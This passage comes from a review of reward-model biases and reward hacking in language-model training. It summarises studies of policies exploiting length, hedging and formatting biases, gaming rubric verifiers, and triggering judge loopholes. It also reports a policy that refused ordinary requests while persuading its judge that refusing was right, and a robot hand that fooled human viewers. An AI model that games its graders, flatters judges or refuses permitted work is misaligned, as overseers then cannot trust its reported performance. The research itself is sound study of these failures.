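| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell right from wrong solutions of similar length, and it scored 83.7% on padded solutions because it rewards length. The four newer models lost between 7.5 and 25 points when the correct solution was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

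With the AllenAI model, padding the correct solution made it lose its lead over the wrong one on about a quarter of the questions. In those cases, length outweighed correctness. The DeBERTa model has the same fault, except that it favors longer answers. A small penalty for padding would be reasonable if both solutions were correct, since a reader might well prefer 171 words to 477 for a school math problem.

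When the researchers removed the part of each reward model's internal signal that separated padded from concise solutions, three of the four newer models recovered most of their lost accuracy. Errors introduced by the padding are therefore probably not the main cause of the loss.

Optimisation amplifies a bias towards short answers just as it amplifies one towards long answers, so a policy trained on a reward that favours short answers could learn to leave out steps that a student needs.

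The direction of a length bias can also depend on the test. On ordinary answers from RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the four newer models' rewards still rose with length (rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47). Those figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts may both call for longer answers and earn higher rewards.

Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation between length and reward within each prompt is more relevant. Among 64 answers to each prompt, its absolute value averaged 0.10 across the five reward models. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The prompts and policies differed, but the drop is large enough to suggest that developers have removed much of the simple preference for length. The padding test shows that length still affects the reward models' scores.

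Hedging is a more consistent problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged, and it fell more for the newer reward models than for the old one. Some penalty is appropriate because a direct correct answer is better than a hedged one, but a wrong answer should score higher when it is hedged. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the Skywork-Llama model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in only 2.4% of cases. The AllenAI model was an exception on one of the four question sets, where it scored the hedged version higher 62.6% of the time.

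The results on agreement in *One Bias After Another* need not conflict with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose reward models were no more sycophantic than people, because the two studies measured different things. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the tone of answers to questions of opinion, where agreeing need not involve an error. In *One Bias After Another*, agreeing always meant endorsing a wrong answer that the reward model could otherwise reject. Its rates of 24% to 63% are closer to the finding of Shapira and colleagues that rewards favoured agreement with a mistake on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

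The researchers also tested whether rewards depend on which language model an answer sounds like. For each of ten models, they measured how typical an answer was of that model's writing compared with the others'. The correlations with reward were weak, about 0.1 on average, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular models. A reward model can therefore give some policies a small advantage for their style alone.

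### How much of the reward gain was length?

Singhal and colleagues ran the experiment that started research into whether policies exploit this kind of bias. They trained reward models on WebGPT's human comparisons and two other datasets, Stack and RLCD, then used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models against them. Stack contains technical questions with labels based on users' votes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote one answer under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones, and the prompts determined the label.

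The policies' answers became longer on all three datasets, and their rewards rose. To measure how much of the rise came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Suppose that 100-token answers earn a reward of 0 and 200-token answers earn 1, both before and after training. If a policy switches from 100-token to 200-token answers, its average reward rises by 1, but rewards within each group don't change, so length accounts for the entire rise.

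Singhal and colleagues also replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length,

r = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 120 to 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. This reward contains no information about the question or about whether the answer is correct. The win rates in the table are against the policy before PPO, with prompted OpenAI models as judges.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
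|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Average length after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of reward gain within length groups | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Average length, length-only reward | 118 tokens | 252 tokens | 98 tokens |
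| Win rate, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the reward gain came from length. On Stack, length accounted for less of the gain, possibly because the starting answers were already close to the length limit. Singhal and colleagues suggest that technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

The 2% is less precise than it looks because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few of the new ones fell into the same groups as the old ones. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as large, which kept the new answers closer in length to the old ones. The share within groups was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD, so length still dominated on WebGPT and RLCD.

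These shares describe reward, not quality. A 230-token answer may well help a reader more than a 100-token one, in which case some of the gain from length reflects better answers. The length-only experiment comes closer to testing this because it judges the finished policies. With 500 test prompts for each dataset, a difference of one or two points between policies trained with the two rewards could easily be due to chance, so the learned rewards produced no detectable improvement over a reward based only on length.

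Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have favoured length themselves, but that doesn't explain all the results. On WebGPT, the policy trained with a length-only reward won almost as often as the one trained with the learned reward, though its answers were about half as long. It also did better than choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting policy, a method that averaged 141 tokens per answer and won only 48% of the time.

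PPO must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the length-only policy from repeating itself, so it had to become more descriptive to write longer outputs. Without the penalty, the policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### From planted labels to policies

Singhal and colleagues started with whatever biases the data contained, while Zhang and colleagues added one deliberately and followed it through every stage. They removed all pairs containing lists or bold text from a version of UltraFeedback and trained a baseline reward model on the rest. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer contained a list or bold text and the rejected one was the same answer without that formatting.

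| Pairs added | Reward model prefers lists | Reward model prefers bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The data is less fragile than the percentages make it look. The original dataset had 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. Zhang and colleagues had removed every other pair containing the pattern, so the added pairs were the reward model's only evidence about lists, and they all favoured lists. In ordinary data, 100 such pairs would be mixed with thousands of others containing lists, some with the opposite label.

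Zhang and colleagues then trained policies with reward models that had planted biases. A policy based on Llama-3-8B wrote more lists and bold text after training. Online DPO and PPO both increased these patterns more than offline DPO did. After one round of online DPO on 20,000 prompts, the policy showed about as much bias as the offline version did after 60,000, and later rounds increased it further. This fits the earlier argument about optimisation pressure, because a policy that keeps generating and scoring new answers has more opportunities to find what the reward model scores highly.

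The baseline reward model preferred lists in only 51% of pairs, which is close to neutral, yet a policy trained with it wrote more lists than the starting policy, which already used many. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that removing the pattern from the training data isn't enough.

Shapira and colleagues' theorem suggests why. Training makes a behaviour more common if it correlates with high reward among the policy's own answers, whatever the reason for the correlation. If the policy's better-organised answers tend to contain lists, selecting for good organisation also selects for lists. A test that removes the list and keeps everything else the same won't detect this effect.

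Lamparth and colleagues found the opposite mismatch. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the Skywork-Llama reward model from the table on padding and hedging, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. That reward model lost 27.1 points of accuracy when the correct answer was hedged. After 600 training steps with four random seeds, the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were still at the starting model's level, although a reward model with this bias might be expected to make the policy overconfident.

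There are several possible reasons. The policy may have hedged so rarely before training that there was little hedging to remove. The confidence a model states when asked is also a different measure from the hedging in its ordinary answers. And 600 steps of training with a KL penalty may have been too weak to change how much the policy hedged.

The policy could still exploit the tendency. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty, the policy became more confident and its accuracy on the factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. A reward model's bias may thus have no visible effect in one training run but appear in another that uses the same reward model with one extra term.

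Biases can also be correlated in the policy's answers. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts about personal conflicts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Disagreeing tactfully presumably takes more words. If so, a reward that favours short answers could make a policy more sycophantic even if it doesn't favour agreement itself. Lamparth and colleagues measured only the association between length and endorsement, so this remains a prediction.

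Reward models also overrate some fully trained chatbots. Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score a range of chatbots' answers to 805 prompts, then compared each chatbot's average scores with its human rating on Chatbot Arena. The scores mostly rose with the ratings, but a few chatbots scored far too high. One of them, a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B trained with SimPO (a relative of DPO), sometimes outscored chatbots that people rated much more highly.

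To measure the problem, Zhu and colleagues compared this chatbot with GPT-4o-mini. If P is the win rate that the human ratings imply and P̂ the one that a reward model's scores imply, their measure is

|P̂ − P| / max(P, 1 − P).

The denominator is the largest possible gap, so the result lies between 0 and 1. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 across the five reward models and was highest for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, which is also one of the four that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

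The overrated chatbots had all been trained with preference optimisation, often using labels from language models. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training introduces biases that the reward models then favour. If so, the scores are inflated because the chatbots and reward models share preferences. But the evidence is a correlation among a small number of chatbots, and it doesn't show which features earned the extra reward.

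### Same answers, different judges

Existing studies can't show how much of a reward model's bias depends on who labelled its data. In a direct test, people, a pairwise model judge and a pointwise model judge would all label the same answers, and researchers would train otherwise identical reward models on each set of labels. The reward models' scores on pairs of answers that differ in one feature would then show how their biases compare. Few such tests appear to exist. As late as August 2025, *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* observed that no one had systematically compared human and model judgements, let alone the reward models trained on them.

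The available comparisons between judges use different answers for each judge, so a difference in length bias may come from the answers. In Zhang and colleagues' dataset counts, which are typical, the preferred answers were 20% longer than the rejected ones in human votes from Chatbot Arena. In GPT-4's verdicts, they were 36% longer on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, but only 13% longer in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored several qualities separately. The AlpacaEval figure suggests that GPT-4 has a stronger length bias than the human voters, but the UltraFeedback figure does not.

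Zhang and colleagues think the separate criteria may explain the smaller gap, which would agree with the experiments in which pointwise scoring was less sensitive to surface features. But the three datasets also differ in their prompts and in the models that answered them, which could account for the smaller gap.

*Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, found that its human annotators and GPT-4o both tended to prefer the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but that the humans tended to prefer the shorter one when the difference was very large. None of these tendencies was strong. If they hold more widely, reward models trained on two datasets labelled by the same people could learn opposite preferences about length, depending on how much the answers in each dataset differ in length.

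Human labels also vary with their source. Lamparth and colleagues cite an analysis by Findeis and colleagues of two human preference datasets, in which the principle "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58.0% of the labels it applied to in one dataset and 40.8% in the other. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated identical responses with the same rubric. Agreement was low, with reliability between 0.09 and 0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and interviews traced the differences to incompatible clinical approaches. The study did not train reward models on these ratings.

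The missing experiment would help distinguish copying from shortcut learning. If a reward model's biases came mainly from copying the judge, they would change with the judge, and a less biased judge would produce a less biased reward model. If they came mainly from shortcut learning, reward models trained on the same answers would end up with similar biases whoever supplied the labels, and a better judge would help much less.

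## Do rubrics or stronger judges prevent it?

Confounding or shortcut learning can cause a trained reward model to score longer responses higher even if its judge has no such bias. Having a judge score every response against a rubric instead removes both causes. But the judge's own biases then affect the policy directly, and the choice of criteria becomes another source of bias.

### From criteria to a reward

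*Rubric-based reinforcement learning* usually starts with rubrics that stay the same throughout training. The later steps repeat many times:

1. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt, often with ten or more weighted criteria.
2. The policy writes a group of responses to the prompt, commonly 16.
3. The verifier reads the prompt, a response and the rubric, and answers yes or no on each criterion.
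4. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets.
5. The training algorithm makes the better-rewarded responses in the group more probable.

The last step often uses GRPO, which compares each reward r with the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four responses earn 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If the fourth response earned its extra 0.25 because the verifier wrongly credited one criterion, the whole training signal for this prompt comes from that mistake. Random mistakes would do little harm because they tend to cancel out across prompts, but a mistake that the verifier makes every time teaches the policy to repeat whatever caused it.

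### The case for rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that reward models trained on preferences overfit superficial features such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. A rubric spells out what a good answer requires, in terms that people can read and correct. It also extends a method that already works well in mathematics, where checking a response against a known answer amounts to using a rubric with one criterion. Gunjal and colleagues want rubrics to draw on expert knowledge, cover common mistakes as well as merits, give facts more weight than style, and contain only criteria that a judge can check separately.

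To test the idea, they had stronger models write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, guided by reference answers. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric method beat training on GPT-4o-mini's plain 1-to-10 scores by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was 7%.

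Rubrics also helped judges of every size prefer practitioner-approved answers to deliberately worsened versions of them. Small judges gained the most, which matters because a judge has to grade every response in training and stronger judges can be expensive. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Rubric Dropout* that their stronger judge cost twenty times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

Two details weaken the case a little. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench results, so part of the 31% may reflect a policy that had learned to score well with that judge. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is more reliable because an answer key determines which choice is correct. The other detail is that the best method showed the judge the rubric and asked for one overall score, which worked better than a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts.

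A further experiment by Gunjal and colleagues suggests that reference answers and rubrics each help, and that combining them helps more. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on plain scores scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer during training raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without a reference answer raised it to 32.0%. A rubric based on a reference answer reached 35.9%, slightly more than the 34.8% from human-written rubrics.

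*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports similar success with lists of yes-or-no questions. A judge scored two responses on each question, and the combined scores determined the winner and loser used for DPO. Of the methods the paper compared, only this one improved Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all five benchmarks. A leading reward model produced much larger gains on one of them but made the policy worse at following detailed instructions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes later work that used rubric rewards for open-ended questions and exact checks for closed ones, and got better results than with either alone.

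The checklist researchers also ran into reward hacking early on. Some of their models wrote a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist that required a direct answer without excessive or off-topic information, and gave it the maximum weight.

### Credit that a response did not earn

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and tracked how often the verifier gave credit wrongly. Their reward allows for negative weights, which mark faults:

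R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides that criterion k holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers the criteria with positive weights, and the second covers those with negative weights, so avoiding a fault earns as much as showing a merit of the same weight. But all the weights in the training data were positive.

They ran the training twice in each field, once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses with the same rubrics. These three models formed a *reference panel*, a group of judges that checks results but plays no part in training.

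Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members reject:

E = Σ wNJ / Σ wN,

where N is 1 for a new credit, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and both are otherwise 0. One dissenting panel member is enough to keep a credit from counting as wrong, so the measure is cautious.

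| | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that were wrong, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that were wrong, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, most of the credit the policy gained late in training was undeserved. Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

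The rise doesn't by itself prove that the policy learned to exploit the verifier. Suppose that between two checks the policy meets 5% of the outstanding criteria, and the verifier wrongly passes another 3%. Then about 38% of the new credits are wrong. If the policy later meets only 1% while the verifier still wrongly passes 3%, that share rises to 75%.

Other results do point to exploitation. In the medical run with the weak verifier, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the verifier's own reward kept climbing. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. By these measures, training with the weak verifier still improved the policy, but stopping halfway would have improved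 it more.

Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B, also using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier but Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the outside judge. On hard HealthBench questions, the outside judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. On science questions, the outside judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. They point out that a constant bias would shift all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it could not make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise.

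The two verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues used made the same kinds of mistake in almost the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. A language model sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups of roughly equal size. In the first, the response met only part of a criterion, for instance by explaining how to stop an egg cooking when the criterion also required an explanation of why that matters. In the second, the verifier credited a claim that the response only implied. In the third, it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the required point.

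Some of the strong verifier's apparent mistakes may actually be the panel's. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using macro-F1, which gives passes and fails equal weight and has a maximum of 100. The panel members scored 79 to 81, the strong verifier 80, and the weak verifier 75 to 76, so there is little reason to assume the panel is right when it disagrees with the strong verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once, so they can't say how much the rates would vary between runs.

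### A correct verdict on an incomplete rubric

The strong verifier came much closer to applying the rubric as the panel would, but it did not make the responses better overall. Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong verifier to train a policy on medical questions, then compared its answers with the starting model's. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% without it.

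The two comparisons separate two kinds of failure. If q is the true quality of a response, the error in its reward is

r(verifier) − q = [r(verifier) − r(panel)] + [r(panel) − q],

where both rewards use the same rubric. The first bracket is verifier error, and a better verifier shrinks it. The second is what the rubric itself gets wrong, and it would remain even if every verdict were correct.

When the judges worked without the rubric, they rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

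| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained policy improved only in completeness, and its answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Nearly all the criteria in the imaginary rubric for boiling an egg rewarded including something, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same fault in real rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature. Only 8.6% went to criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content. Over training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

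The policy writes without access to the rubric, which probably adds to the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric into the starting model's instructions, its reward from the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.75, about twice the weak-verifier run's peak. So the model could already write most of what the medical rubrics required, but it normally lacked the list of required points. A policy without that list can raise its reward by covering everything that might be on it.

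The 78.4% needs some caution because the judges without a rubric still had detailed instructions to penalise padding, count false claims, and rank a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. Judges with a plainer prompt might have favoured the long answers more. The factual correctness score also depends on the number of errors, so an answer nearly three times as long would score lower even if each claim were just as reliable. Across training, the number of wrong claims rose as more of the criteria that reward inclusion were met, but the proportion of claims that were wrong hardly rose.

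The decline is real in the sense that readers still have to deal with those extra errors, but its size depends on how much one values brevity. On HealthBench questions, where answers grew to only 1.7 times their original length, the overall rating fell much less, from 4.64 to 4.41.

A stronger verifier limited the damage. By GPT-5.4's scores alone, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Responses to medical questions grew to 4.1 times their original length with the weak verifier and 2.8 times with the strong one. A verifier that accepts vague or partial coverage presumably rewards the policy more for mentioning everything.

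### Adding one known bias

In these experiments the judges had many biases at once, and nobody knew their size. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a more direct test called CHERRL. They started with an ordinary rubric judge and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature:

J(biased) = J(clean) + αb.

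A second judge sets b to 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α was 0.5 in the main runs. The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the biased score and also recorded the clean one. A control run had no bonus, so a difference between the runs can be traced to the bonus. The judge behind the clean score lacks the added bias but presumably has others.

Wang and colleagues tested each of four features on instruction following and health questions: particular words, a warm tone with phrases of blessing, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. They dated the start of hacking to the first step at which the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among the top-scoring responses. They repeated this with twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result.

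They also calculated how strongly each feature was associated with real success during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. The *odds ratio* divides the odds that a successful response has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one has it. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in successful responses. The table's last column gives the trained policy's benchmark score, on IFBench for instruction following and on HealthBench for health.

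| Task and added bias | Odds ratio | Onset step | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions:** particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| No added bias | – | – | 33.3 |
| Before training | – | – | 31.7 |
| **Health:** warm tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
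| No added bias | – | – | 47.4 |
| Before training | – | – | 42.8 |

All six biased runs ended with lower scores than the control. Training on instructions with any of the three biases left the policy worse than no training. On health questions, two of the biases cancelled most of the benefit of training, and self-praise did more harm.

In both tasks, the features with higher odds ratios took hold sooner. With three features per task, chance would produce both orderings about once in 36 times. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good responses that contain it, so the policy produces the feature and collects the bonus more often. This would make a length bias more likely to take hold, because length often accompanies useful content.

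The link between overlap and timing is less certain than the harm from the bonus, because the researchers set the bonus themselves but only measured the odds ratios. Self-praise may have started late partly because the policy rarely wrote it at first, regardless of how it related to success. The start of the three-part format is also uncertain, ranging from step 301 to step 443 depending on the threshold used.

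In two of the eight settings, the policy never adopted the feature that would have earned the bonus, which was a warm tone in instruction following and a three-part format in health answers. Wang and colleagues think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to come across them in the time available. A judge's bias is harmless as long as no response triggers it, but longer training might have changed the result.

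Once hacking began, most features spread fast, and the share of responses containing them rose by at least 40 percentage points in the next 100 steps. The three-part format spread more slowly, apparently because it was hard for the small policy to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. The size of the bonus mattered less here. The format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses whether α was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

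### Which flaw will a policy exploit?

If a policy has to come across a flaw before it can exploit it, a judge's error rate doesn't fully measure the danger. Suppose a verifier accepts all good responses and 20% of bad ones. If its mistakes are random, a good response earns 1 and a bad one earns 0.2 on average, so training still moves towards good responses, but more slowly. If the 20% is instead all the bad responses with a certain feature, the policy can earn full reward on every prompt by always producing that feature, without getting better at the task.

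For random errors, the gap between good and bad responses shrinks to

J = 1 − a − b,

where a is the share of bad responses that the verifier accepts and b is the share of good ones that it rejects. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, conclude that whether the policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a policy can trigger can stop its progress or ruin it. The evidence comes mainly from mathematics, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

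*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), one of the studies in the review, tested this with deliberately designed errors and found that neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome. In one test, as Gupta and Joshi describe it, a verifier that accepted any response containing a specific irrelevant keyword reduced the policy's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When another trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

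Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether anyone could tell in advance which of a judge's flaws a policy would exploit. They studied 14 patterns that some judges accept as correct although the response contains no solution. For each pattern they calculated its *exposure*,

exposure = N × p × a,

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is how often the starting policy writes the pattern, and a is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that the policy writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.0. Another pattern that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that makes up only 0.3% of responses, has an exposure of 0.7. The judge is far more vulnerable to the second, but the policy will collect rewards from the first about three times as fast.

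The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems. It rarely produced these patterns on its own, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data they had seeded with the patterns at rates of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates between runs so that the pattern the judge favoured most was not always the most common one.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in only two. In six further runs, the researchers planted two patterns each, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six. It was less reliable when the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and was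 correct in three of four runs.

All the exploitation took place on hard problems. At first, the vulnerable judges accepted only about a fifth of responses to these problems, so a response that tricked the judge scored higher than most of its group and received a large advantage. On easy problems, most responses were correct, so a trick earned little extra.

This is close to the condition that Shapira and colleagues proved for any behaviour. With a yes-or-no reward, the covariance between a pattern and the reward is p(a − q), where q is the judge's acceptance rate over all responses. Exposure leaves out q. A refined score that Lyu and colleagues tested puts it back and divides by the standard deviation of the reward:

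p(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)).

On easy problems q is high, so many patterns score below zero and should disappear. The refined score separated exploited patterns from the rest even better than exposure did.

A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues trained the same starting policies with two judges, one of which its developers had fine-tuned from the other to check answers. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on more than 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. Ordinary test answers almost never contain such patterns, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal this weakness.

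These judges compared a final answer with a reference and did not express preferences, so the results may not carry over directly to a bias toward long or flattering answers. Such a bias raises the reward by small degrees and doesn't let an empty response pass as correct. A policy would also find it more easily. A policy has to produce a strange string of text by chance before it can exploit it, but the responses in almost any group differ in length, so a judge that favours longer ones rewards length from the first step. The experiment also used a single small policy and planted patterns. Without the planted patterns, the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps.

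### Larger judges and judges that reason

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the judge's strength more systematically in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. They then trained three policies against these judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

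When judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters gave scores without reasoning first, every policy trained with them ended up with near-perfect scores from its own judge and poor scores from GPT-OSS-120B. With larger judges, the GPT-OSS-120B scores peaked higher and declined later, but they still declined. A KL penalty did not prevent the decline either.

In one experiment, rubrics didn't stop policies from hacking the judge. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a 14-billion-parameter judge used the rubrics both when it learned to score and when it trained the policies. The judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policies still hacked it in much the same way. The judge gave one overall score with the rubric as a guide, so the experiment doesn't test scoring by a weighted sum of separate verdicts.

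Judges that reasoned before scoring did not reliably prevent the problem. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about as well as the judge with rubrics did, at 89.3, but the policies trained with it also earned high scores from GPT-OSS-120B. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from another high-scoring policy, trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, and found that it refused ordinary requests and added text meant to persuade a judge that refusing was right. GPT-OSS-120B kept giving such responses high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against them.

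The reasoning judge was trained to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning as well as its scores. When Liu and colleagues trained the judge without that imitation, the policies again scored well only with the judge used to train them. The imitation may have passed on the larger model's weaknesses along with its standards, so a response that got an undeserved high score from one judge would also get one from the other.

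## Can an evaluation by a similar judge reveal the problem?

To find out whether training worked, developers usually compare the new policy's answers with the old one's. The improvement they measure has two parts:

measured gain = real gain + gain from the judge's bias.

If a judge adds a bonus b for each unit of length, it measures a gain of Δq + bΔℓ, where Δq is the change in quality and Δℓ is the change in length. Suppose training makes a policy's answers 200 words longer and lowers their quality by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale. The table shows how often each of four evaluators would prefer the new answers to the old ones.

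| Evaluator | Bonus per 100 words | Measured gain | New policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same bias as the training judge | +0.4 | +0.5 | 62% |
| Half that bias | +0.2 | +0.1 | 52% |
| No length bias | 0 | −0.3 | 43% |
| Prefers short answers | −0.2 | −0.7 | 33% |

The new policy is worse than the old one, but the first evaluator rates it much better and the second rates it slightly better. The last two show the decline, though the fourth exaggerates it. An evaluator with a bias of its own can still be useful. For example, one that overrated bulleted lists would also put the new policy at 43%, as long as training hadn't changed how often the policy wrote lists.

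The gains measured by two evaluators differ by (b₁ − b₂)Δℓ. Real quality cancels out, so a disagreement shows that at least one evaluator is biased about something that training changed, though it doesn't show which evaluator. If b₁ and b₂ are equal, the evaluators agree however large the bias is. This makes the win rates of Singhal and colleagues' length-only policies hard to interpret, because they came from other models' judgements.

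### People at both ends

The shared judge can also be human. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) notes that developers train a reward model because they have no formula for what people want, so they have nothing to check it against directly. Instead, they train a policy with it and ask people whether the policy's answers are good. Human approval is both the training signal and the test, so the paper concludes that failures in training and evaluation will be correlated.

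In one of their examples, a robot hand was trained to grasp an object using feedback from people watching flat images. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of reaching for it, because the viewers couldn't tell the difference. A second group of people watching the same images would presumably have approved too, but a sensor on the object would have shown that the hand wasn't grasping it. Giving people more time doesn't necessarily help. In another study that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

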